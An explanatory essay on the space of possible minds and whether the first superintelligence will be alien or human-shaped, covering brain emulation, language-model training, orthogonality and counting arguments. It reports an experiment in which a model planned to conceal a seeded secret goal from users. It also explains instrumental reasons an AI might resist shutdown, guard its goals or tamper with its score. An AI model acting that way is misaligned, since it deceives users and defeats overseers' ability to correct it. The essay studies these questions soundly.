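# Alien minds and human-shaped minds: how varied intelligence could be, and which kind of superintelligence may come first

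## What is an alien mind, and what is a human-shaped one?

The space of possible minds, or mind design space, is the set of all minds that could exist, whether evolved, engineered or copied from a living brain. Human minds are one small group within it. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), an alien mind is one that differs greatly from a human mind in its workings, concepts or motives, whether or not it comes from another planet. A human-shaped mind has workings or motives that are copied from, modelled on or closely similar to a human's. If someone produces a mind far more capable than any person's, it could be of either kind, and sensible preparations for one may be poor for the other.

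There is no agreed definition of a mind. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines a mind broadly as an intelligence that exists in an actual body or program and knows about its surroundings. A person and a crow both qualify, and so would a sufficiently capable program, whether or not it feels anything.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman began this discussion in 1984, when he asked researchers to compare how different systems work and what they can do, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later drew humanity as a tiny circle on a map of possible minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) asked which parts of that space contain conscious minds. By 2026, people at AI companies were discussing the subject too. In February, three researchers at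 Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), considered in *The Persona Selection Model* whether an AI assistant is best thought of as a rigid program, an alien or something like a digital human, and argued, with reservations, for the last of these. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), used the word "alien" instead, in *An Alien Mind*.

### Superintelligence and four routes to it

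A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to the book, reproduces it. RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica* (2020) recounts that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Both definitions cover only performance, not how the mind works or which goals it has, so a superintelligence could be human-shaped or alien. Pachocki cautions that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous before it meets the definition, because it only has to surpass people at enough things.

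Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain as software. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the aim as a model so faithful to the scanned brain that it behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*, and Bostrom outlined the steps in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would then map the connections between the nerve cells. Engineers would combine this map with models of how each type of cell behaves and run the result on a large computer. This would require very sophisticated equipment, but Bostrom thinks it would need no new theoretical breakthrough, because engineers could copy a brain without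 understanding how it produces thought.

Biological enhancement raises the intelligence of living people, such as through genetic engineering. Bostrom saw limits to it because machine hardware can ultimately process far more information than brain tissue. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, enhancement alone might yield a weak form of superintelligence.

Brain-like AI uses the brain's principles of learning and motivation without copying any particular brain. In his book-length *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's). His chapter *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, describes a "learning subsystem" that learns from scratch and makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex. The rest is the "steering subsystem",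 a set of specific evolved reflexes in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes says supplies the drives. An engineer could imitate the learning subsystem and replace the human drives with something quite different.

The last route, which the AI industry is taking, is to train large neural networks on data. The closest match in Bostrom's 2014 article, though not an exact one, is the path he labelled "brute force", in which a great deal of computing power makes up for a lack of understanding. Pachocki describes today's systems in similar terms, as "grown more than designed", the product of one simple optimisation step repeated an enormous number of times. Bostrom's book also discusses brain-computer interfaces and networks of people and organisations. He thought interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, and in the diagrams, organisations matter mostly because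 they help the other routes.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict how a vast amount of mostly human writing continues. Marks and colleagues explain that this teaches the model a lot, because it can hardly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, without some grasp of long multiplication. They also had a pretrained model continue a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly pursued the same job and gave her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants.

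A persona is a character that a language model produces consistently. After pretraining, the model can produce a great many personas. Developers then post-train it by adjusting its weights on sample conversations so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. Through this process, the model settles into one persona, the assistant that users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and goals to the assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel, but much riskier to ascribe them to the network that generates it.

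Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The reward may depend on whether the model solved a problem, or on whether its actions fit a written set of principles. According to Pachocki, another AI usually makes the second judgement. Unlike pretraining, which pulls a model towards what a person would have written next, reinforcement learning will strengthen a method that no human would use if the method works.

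A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Much of recent models' ability comes from it. Developers also read it for signs of unwanted aims. They reason that if training rewards only the result and ignores the chain of thought, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

### Six ways to be unlike us

We can safely assume that a human stranger feels anger and sadness, sees and hears, and speaks a language. *Mind Design Space*, a short Alignment Forum wiki entry, traces these common features to the pressures under which our ancestors evolved, and warns that we cannot expect a random alien or AI to share them. A mind can be alien in one respect and quite familiar in others, but this is easy to miss because in people the features occur together. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much confusion results,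 with some writers calling an AI alien because of its abilities, some because of its goals and others because of its ideas. We should therefore distinguish six ways a mind can differ from ours: in its abilities, goals, ideas, origin, workings and experience.

Origin and material are the easiest differences between minds to see, and probably the least informative. Yampolskiy sorts minds by origin into those copied from an existing mind, those that evolved and those that somebody designed. A faithful brain emulation would run on computer chips like any other program, but it would think as the scanned person did and want the same things. Hardly anyone would call an octopus's mind human-shaped, even though it has nerve cells and evolved on Earth, as we did.

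A mind's inner workings are how it learns and processes information. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, notes that an animal learns continuously throughout its life, while a language model starts up from fixed weights, processes some text and stops. The two also learn by different methods, as far as anyone knows how the brain learns. Marks and colleagues accept that the networks are very different from brains and that their training is quite unlike human learning. They still find the behaviour of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, "shockingly human-like", so a mind can evidently behave much as a human does even if it works very differently inside.

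A mind may also have a strange profile of abilities. Language models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Karpathy explains that evolution favours all-round competence because an animal that fails at any one of its tasks may die, whereas a model's strengths depend on what its training happened to cover. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to those of a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C and gives the same belief to a character. The novelist still intends the character to be an ordinary person. If they are right, a mind can have an odd set of abilities and still have human-like intentions.

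Concepts are harder to discuss, because the interesting cases are the ones people cannot put into words. Pierucci and colleagues separate ideas that people were unlikely to reach but understand once they hear them from distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call an AI's internal trace of the second kind a "xeno-representation". Whether trained models contain any is an empirical question. A missing word is not enough to make a distinction alien. Russian speakers must choose between a word for lighter blue and a word for darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference without having the two words. An AI with alien concepts could still have an ordinary aim. For example, a medical program might sort scans by a property that no doctor could grasp, but use it only to give the diagnosis the doctor had asked for.

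An experiment by Marks and colleagues illustrates the reverse case, human concepts with strange motives. They asked the model Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a few words about not revealing a secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips, then planned, in ordinary terms, to keep the conversation on the user's needs so that the goal would stay hidden. This is weak evidence about the model's actual goals, since the researchers had supplied the premise of a secret, and they think the model borrowed the paperclips from well-known stories about AI takeover. But it does show that everyday ideas such as secrecy and other people's needs can serve an aim that no person has. Karpathy also expects real differences in motive. Evolution gave animals drives for survival, status and reproduction, while language models are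 under pressure to imitate text, complete tasks for reward and win users' approval.

A mind's experience is what it is like, if anything, to be that mind. Shanahan suggests that the aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in a machine. For example, we might build an AI that is plainly aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Such a system could still have our concepts and be good at our kinds of work. Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an AI feels emotion, because a model trained on human writing will tend to reproduce expressions of emotion either way.

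### Three definitions of "human-shaped"

Whether the first superintelligence is alien or human-shaped depends partly on how closely a mind must resemble a human one to count as human-shaped. Most uses of the term fit one of three definitions, each broader than the last.

- Strict: the mind is a human brain, or a copy of a particular one that is faithful enough to keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality.
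- Middle: the strict cases count, and so does a mind whose workings and basic drives both follow the human pattern, even though nobody copied an individual brain.
- Loose: a close likeness to people in either workings or motives is enough, whatever its source. A model trained on human writing can count.

None of the three definitions depends on abilities or experience. A superintelligence will by definition differ from us in abilities, and there is no accepted test for experience. Even on the loose definition, a mind needs more than human concepts to count as human-shaped. Otherwise, a machine that cared only about paperclips would qualify as long as it thought about them in our terms.

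| Route | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, if faithful | Yes | Yes |
| Biological enhancement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain-like AI | No | Only with human-like drives | Yes |
| Networks trained on data | No | No | Only if their motives resemble a person's |

Bostrom thought emulation would probably work badly before it worked well, producing "a distorted human-ish mind". Such a mind would fail the strict definition but, depending on the damage, might meet the middle one. In Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes "controlled" brain-like AGI, whose motives the programmers choose, from "social-instinct" AGI, which has something like the human social drives. Only the social-instinct kind meets the middle definition.

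If networks trained on data reach superintelligence before anyone has emulated a brain or worked out the brain's own methods, the first superintelligence will be alien under the strict and middle definitions, whatever its character. Under the loose definition it might be human-shaped, and finding out would require studying how training had shaped it. Forecasters who use the strict definition therefore mainly need to predict which technology will arrive first. Those who use the loose definition also need a view about the psychology of trained networks, so the two groups could give opposite answers even if they agreed on every date.

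But the loose definition counts a controlled brain-like AI as human-shaped if its workings resemble ours, even when its goals do not. That resemblance may not reassure anyone worried about what the AI will do. The definition also leaves unclear whether to judge a language model by its network or by the assistant the network produces. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme pictures. In one, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. In the other, called the "shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, the network has inscrutable aims and merely play-acts the assistant. If the shoggoth picture is correct, the assistant could meet the loose definition while the network met none of the three definitions.

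## How varied could minds be?

In 1984, Sloman proposed studying the space of possible minds, and he had firm views about its structure, though he did not map it. The science writer Philip Ball quotes him in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman began with familiar differences, such as those between adults and infants, between chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between identical computers running different programs. He rejected both a single line between minds and mindless things and a smooth scale from less mind to more. He expected many separate breaks, and "not two but many extremes".

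A break of this kind might be an ability that a system either has or lacks. Yampolskiy lists fifteen contrasts from Sloman's paper, and several of them fit. Only some systems can model other agents, put a goal off until later, or have motives about their own motives, as a smoker does who wishes he did not want cigarettes. A system could have any one of these abilities without the others, so there is no single ranking from worse to better. Ball thinks the mapping that Sloman called for has scarcely begun.

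In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky maps possible minds as a sphere. Humans are a tiny dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but are still recognisable as people in some sense. A larger region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere holds minds-in-general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. Yudkowsky puts natural selection outside the sphere, in a wider space of optimisation processes, because it produces complicated designs without being a mind. He concludes that "AI" is a poor category, because two AIs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

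*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why the human dot is so small by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem far apart to us because we judge them on a human scale. If we saw their brains side by side, we might not be able to tell which was whose, and the brains would look even more alike under a microscope. But the example also shows a weakness in any such map, because the distance between two minds depends on what we choose to compare, and nobody has a unit for it. Bostrom notes that differences that look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions. It is reasonable to say that all humans share one basic design, but the proportions of Yudkowsky's drawing do not measure anything.

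### An empty corner

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) plots things on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick has hardly any of either. Shanahan leaves one corner empty, the one for beings with a high capacity for consciousness but almost no likeness to humans, and calls it the "void of inscrutability". He places early-2024 chatbots near its edge because they are very human-like in their command of language but in other ways more exotic than a bee or an octopus.

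His reason for leaving the corner empty comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them in public. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, argues that we come to call a creature conscious by meeting it in a shared world and seeing purpose in what it does. With an octopus this is fairly easy, since a diver can follow the animal, touch it and put new objects within its reach.

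Shanahan also imagines a harder case, in which explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Scientists discover that the activity inside the cube is a computation, and then that it simulates a small world with an agent moving about in it. Engineers add an object to that world and control it from outside, so people can interact with the agent. They still do not know whether it is conscious, but they can now start to find out, as they did with the octopus. If every attempt failed and the behaviour stayed complex but unintelligible, Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" would have no use, and there would be no hidden fact for it to describe.

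Anyone who agrees with the philosopher Thomas Nagel will reject this. On Nagel's view, there could be something it is like to be such a creature even if no human could conceive of that experience, so the corner might be full. Shanahan calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is "purely rhetorical". Even if he is right about consciousness, his argument doesn't limit how strange a capable machine could be. He accepts that an entity's behaviour could be as complex as a whole human society's and still make no sense to us.

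### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy argues that if minds are physical, software can accurately simulate human and animal minds. We can therefore treat every mind as a program that behaves intelligently once it has a real or virtual body. A program is a finite string of ones and zeros, so each mind corresponds to a whole number.

Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying it and changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1 produces a new mind, if knowing one different fact is enough to make a different mind. Repeating the step produces another new mind each time, without end. The set of minds is also countable, because every mind has its own whole number. This means that all minds could be put in a single list, with each one appearing after a finite number of others. In a second version of the proof, each new mind pauses for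 one nanosecond longer after every step of its computation.

This proof shows very little about variety, because an infinite set of minds could be nearly uniform or wildly diverse. If M is a faithful emulation of a schoolteacher, the proof gives us infinitely many versions of that teacher who disagree about a number, and all of them fit inside Yudkowsky's dot.

We learn even less from it about minds that anyone could build. Larger numbers take more memory to store, and Yampolskiy accepts that physics limits the size of any mind that runs on something physical. Only finitely many programs fit within a fixed length limit. Nobody could list all the possible minds either. A computer would have to go through the whole numbers one by one and keep those that encode minds, but Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program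 has an interesting property of this sort. Yampolskiy gets round this by putting an arbitrary time limit on each check, which would presumably miss some minds.

Yudkowsky asks us to consider minds that take up to a trillion bits to specify. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so 300 bits already allow more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. With up to a trillion bits, a claim that all minds do X has about two to the trillionth power chances to fail, because one exception is enough to refute it, and a claim that some mind does X has the same number of chances to hold. So we should be very suspicious of any claim that no intelligent being would ever spend its existence counting sand. Yudkowsky thinks people usually reach such conclusions by imagining what they themselves would do in the mind's place.

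The numbers make the point look somewhat stronger than it is. Most strings of bits are not minds, and the "chances" are not independent, since vast numbers of the candidates are trivial variants of one another. Some universal claims are also safe. For example, no program of any length can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that a claim about all minds needs a reason that applies to all minds, such as a theorem or a law of physics, and that familiarity is not enough. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and adds that we can still discuss what most minds would be like. If most designs share a property that we dislike, an unusual design may lack it. How much we can infer from this about the mind that somebody actually builds depends on how the builders choose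 among the possible designs.

### A measure of intelligence that does not mention people

To compare minds as varied as these, we need a standard that does not assume a human body, language or way of thinking. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

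The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. It is simply a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
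- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
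- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one will win twice as often as a player who always guesses two. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change its guess. A high universal score requires this sort of success across a huge range of environments, including many that the agent has never met.

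The formula does not refer to people or to how the agent chooses its actions. Legg and Hutter point out that the agent, π, could be a program that outputs the digits of a number, or a human pressing buttons. They regard intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, and accept that these could be capacities humans lack. Two agents could therefore have the same score but very different internal workings. Legg and Veness (2011) call the definition "non-anthropocentric" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

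The measure is still not neutral, because its weights favor simplicity. Legg and Hutter justify this preference by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters because different weights could rank the same agents differently. No program can work out K exactly for every environment, so Legg and Veness had to approximate the measure to build a test from it.

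Legg and Hutter also assume in their formula that an agent's competence is separate from its aims. The environment supplies the reward, so the same agent might be rewarded for winning at chess in one environment and for solving a puzzle in another. They chose this arrangement because an agent with a single built-in goal would be too inflexible for their purposes. Whether competence and aims are so clearly separate in real minds is disputed.

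### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or only to calculate digits of pi forever.

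By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He admits some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

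The natural objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is worth doing and then want to do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, this objection fails, because learning cannot produce a desire by itself. Bostrom also offers three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. It might be highly intelligent without having those motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a powerful planner so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Critics have called this last suggestion question-begging, since it is hard to see how anything could reason about means without wanting some end. Even if they are right, the thesis could still hold, because an agent could have an overriding desire to count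 sand.

The opposing tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?*, an article from Oxford University Press, summarises the Kantian position as the view that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that learning more should change a person's desires, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. If so, a large part of Yudkowsky's map might contain no highly intelligent minds. An unintelligent mind could devote itself to counting grains of sand, but any mind that became wise enough would stop.

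Bostrom replies that "rational" can mean more than "intelligent". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be brilliant at predicting events and making plans. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, and a superintelligence may lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

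This reply succeeds partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence, and a Kantian may find it unsatisfying. A superintelligence by definition exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, which presumably includes thinking about ethics. It would be odd if it could master physics and politics but not grasp moral reasons that an ordinary adult can. Defenders of the thesis can answer that it could grasp these reasons without acting on them. A swindler understands what a promise is and why his victims will feel betrayed, and uses this understanding to rob them. To rule out a superintelligent swindler, the Kantian has to show that fully understanding a moral reason always brings a motive strong enough to override competing motives, which nobody has shown for humans, let alone for all possible minds.

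It is also not certain what Kantians believe. A reader commenting on the Oxford University Press article objected that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal, meaning that it doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. On this reading, rational beings need not want the same things, but they share a constraint on how they may pursue what they want. The sand-counter could then keep counting sand, though it might be unable to justify running over swimmers to reach more of it. Bostrom's distinction still applies, because a machine could plan extremely well without being an agent that considers whether its conduct is justified.

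The article also suggests that superintelligences could reliably look after us only if they understood first-hand what it is like to have goals and suffer setbacks, which would make them rational agents in Kant's sense. Their values would then converge, but perhaps not on anything good for us. For example, they might discover some cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant, and an AI that began as our friend might reluctantly set us aside. So even if Kant was right and minds become less varied as they grow wiser, their values could still be alien to us.

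### What narrows the space

Even if goals can vary freely, there are limits on how minds can work. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite computing power could solve any problem by trying every option. No physical mind can do this. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 40,000 years to try every 100-bit key. Any real mind must therefore take shortcuts and settle for answers that are good enough. Minds that face the same world may even find some of the same shortcuts, although only studies of trained networks can show whether they do.

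Limited computation also rules out AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised. AIXI would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but no computer could run it in full. Yudkowsky calls it "awfully stupid" for something with infinite power, because it could not recognise itself in a mirror, and he doubts that we would call it a mind.

On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly assumes that even powerful minds face trade-offs, so a mind that excels in some respects must be weaker in others. This is plausible, but it does not clearly reduce the variety of possible minds. Trade-offs rule out a mind that is perfect at everything, but they also give minds a reason to specialise in different ways.

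Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence suggests a more surprising limit. Some subgoals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is self-preservation. The sand-counter and the pi-calculator might place no value on their own existence, but neither can do its work if somebody switches it off, so each has a reason to stay running. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged. If the sand-counter lets someone turn it into a pi-calculator, less sand will get counted, which is a bad result by its present standards.

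The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had earlier proposed a longer list, which Yampolskiy reproduces. It includes self-improvement, acquiring resources and using them efficiently, and guarding against "counterfeit utility", which roughly means fake success, such as an agent gets by tampering with its own score. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

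These are tendencies, and Bostrom describes several situations in which they would fail. An agent might change its final goals so that others can trust it. If it could prove that it now values keeping its promises for their own sake, it could make deals that others would previously have refused. It might also have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. A program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any one copy. Bostrom also imagines a population of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that it resembles a "functional soup" more than a society of separate individuals. Goals might survive in such a population even if no particular individual does.

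Researchers disagree more about whether cooperation belongs on the list. Yampolskiy reports that Mark Waser wanted to add it because being social is a great way to achieve one's goals, while Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered the same idea and concluded the opposite. The answer probably depends on whether the agent has partners strong enough to be worth cooperating with. Instrumental convergence makes the behaviour of minds more predictable, including some unwelcome behaviour, but it doesn't make their final goals any more human.

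The philosopher Susan Schneider has tried to reason in this way about extraterrestrials. Her chapter *Alien Minds*, in the collection *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, argues that any alien civilisation we encounter is likely to be a form of superintelligent AI. She thinks such beings would probably be conscious, and she tries to identify their likely goals and mental abilities, paying particular attention to what she calls biologically inspired superintelligences.

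Bostrom's paper helps explain why biological inspiration would matter so much. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. We might know what its designers intended and trust that they succeeded, we might know which mind they copied, or we might work out which subgoals would serve almost any aim. With an extraterrestrial AI, we would know nothing about the designers' intentions and could begin only with the subgoals. But if its makers had modelled it on themselves, we could predict a little more. Bostrom thinks an evolved alien might well have motives to do with food, injury, predators or its young, and that a social species might also resent free-riders or care about reputation. A machine modelled on such creatures could inherit some of these motives. Bostrom is cautious about assuming this even when the original is a human brain, because copying or later enhancement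 could easily corrupt the motives. With an alien original, we would also have to guess what its motives were.

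## Does that variety make an alien mind likely?

Human minds fill such a small part of the space of possible minds that it is tempting to expect the first superintelligence to be alien. This is a counting argument, an inference from "most possible minds have this property" to "the mind we build will probably have it". It can be set out as follows:

1. Human-shaped minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds.
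2. The first superintelligence will be one of the possible minds.
3. Therefore, the first superintelligence will probably be alien.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet the next email you receive will probably make sense, because people do not choose their letters at random. The argument also needs the premise that the process producing the first superintelligence does not favour human-shaped designs strongly enough to make up for their rarity.

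Stating this premise properly requires a probability measure, which assigns to each group of designs the chance that the mind somebody builds will belong to it. Suppose there are a million alien designs for every human-shaped one. If every design is equally likely, the chance of a human-shaped mind is about one in a million. If the builders' methods make each human-shaped design a million times as likely as each alien one, the chance is one in two, even though the number of designs is the same.

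Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that creationists reason in the same way about biology. They count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that hardly any would work, and conclude that nothing could have found a working one by chance. This overlooks natural selection, which does not search at random. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith notes in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs* that factories produce cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

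If the space of minds is infinite, the designs cannot all be equally likely. Yampolskiy's proof yields an endless list of minds. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but equal probabilities would add up to 0 if each were zero and to more than 1 if each were above zero. Carlsmith accepts that an infinite space of goals needs a measure instead of a count. He adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's weights, so those settings can literally be counted.

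The right measure also depends on the technology. A faithful emulation is human-shaped on every definition, and a trained network is alien on the strict and middle ones, however large the space of possible minds is. The counting argument therefore matters mainly for trained networks under the loose definition, where it is still unclear whether the network's motives will resemble a person's.

### Are most possible minds cleverer than ours?

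A claim by Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, shows how reasoning about possible minds goes wrong without a measure. They treat the space of minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms, observe that human minds can run only a limited number of these, and conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. They credit Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox with describing this as another Copernican revolution, which removes humans from the centre of the space of minds.

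At most, the observation shows that most possible minds are not human. Those minds could be more intelligent than us, less intelligent, or too different to rank. The inference might work if every program above a certain length were more intelligent than a person, because only finitely many programs are shorter than that. But adding useless instructions makes a program longer without making it more intelligent.

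"Most" is also ambiguous in an infinite set, because the proportion depends on the order in which we list the members. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, half of them are even. If we instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, then the next two odd numbers, and so on, we still include every number, but the proportion of even numbers approaches a third. A measure would remove the ambiguity, but it could easily reverse the conclusion. If we halved a program's weight for each extra bit of length, much as Legg and Hutter weighted environments, short programs would have most of the weight, and most of those are presumably not very intelligent.

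The May 2026 blog post *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the same problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with all three corners touching the circle. If someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two ends at random, we can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only when the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
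- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chord is longer when the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the chord is longer when the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

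Each method gives equal chances to a different set of possibilities, and the puzzle doesn't specify which method to use. Counting minds has the same problem, because we could get three different forecasts by giving equal chances to every program, to every set of network weights, or to every final goal.

A commenter on the post replied that this hardly helps the optimist. Almost all ways of spreading probability over minds give very little to minds that care about human happiness, unless someone deliberately puts a lot of specific information into the distribution. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet natural selection produces legs repeatedly. A process can therefore make a rare property common. The commenter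 is still right that the specific information has to come from somewhere. A vast amount of human writing is a plausible source, so the dispute is over how much of what makes us human a network learns from it.

### Twenty traits

How likely an alien mind is depends heavily on the process that produces it. Suppose a mind has twenty traits, such as fear of injury or loyalty to friends, and each either matches the human pattern or doesn't. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations is human in every respect. If a coin toss settles each trait, that combination will come up about once in a million attempts.

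Now suppose training sets each trait to its human value with probability 0.95. The chance that all twenty match is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. This is roughly 376,000 times as high as with coin tosses, even though the space of minds is the same size.

| Chance that each trait is human | All twenty match | At least seventeen match | Average number of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 1 in 776 | 10 |
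| 95% | About 36% | About 98% | 1 |
| 99% | About 82% | Over 99.9% | 0.2 |

Even if each trait has a 95% chance of matching the human one, a mind with twenty traits will differ from ours in at least one about 64% of the time. With a hundred traits, a complete match would happen only 0.6% of the time. So a process that mostly copies us will usually leave some difference. Whether that difference makes the mind alien depends on how close a likeness we require. If seventeen matches out of twenty are enough, nearly every mind this process produces would count as human-like.

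These figures assume that the traits are independent, meaning that getting one wrong does not affect the chance of getting another wrong. Real traits are unlikely to behave like this. If training produced either a completely human pattern or a completely alien one, each trait could still be human 95% of the time, but all twenty would match in 95% of minds and none would match in the other 5%. At the other extreme, every mind could have exactly one wrong trait, with the errors spread evenly across the twenty traits, and no mind would match completely. The example also treats every difference as equally serious, although a missing sense of smell would worry us much less than a lack of compassion.

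### How much of the space can training reach?

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, called Yudkowsky's map of mind space extremely misleading. He wrote that real data with many dimensions almost always cluster on thin, tangled surfaces with enormous gaps between them, rather than filling a sphere like Yudkowsky's. He expects the minds engineers could build in the near future to cluster the same way, and to be more like ours than the map suggests.

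Pope's first reason is that only a few learning methods seem to work well. Researchers have tried many others, such as networks that edit their own weights, mostly with poor results. The most successful method is largely predicting data, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning added, and Pope thinks the brain does something similar. Since the method's inventors were mostly not trying to copy the brain, he takes the resemblance as evidence that evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution. His second reason is that developers have few sources of data large enough to train a powerful model, and most of these are human text. He thinks the kind of mind that results depends more on the data than on the details of the method.

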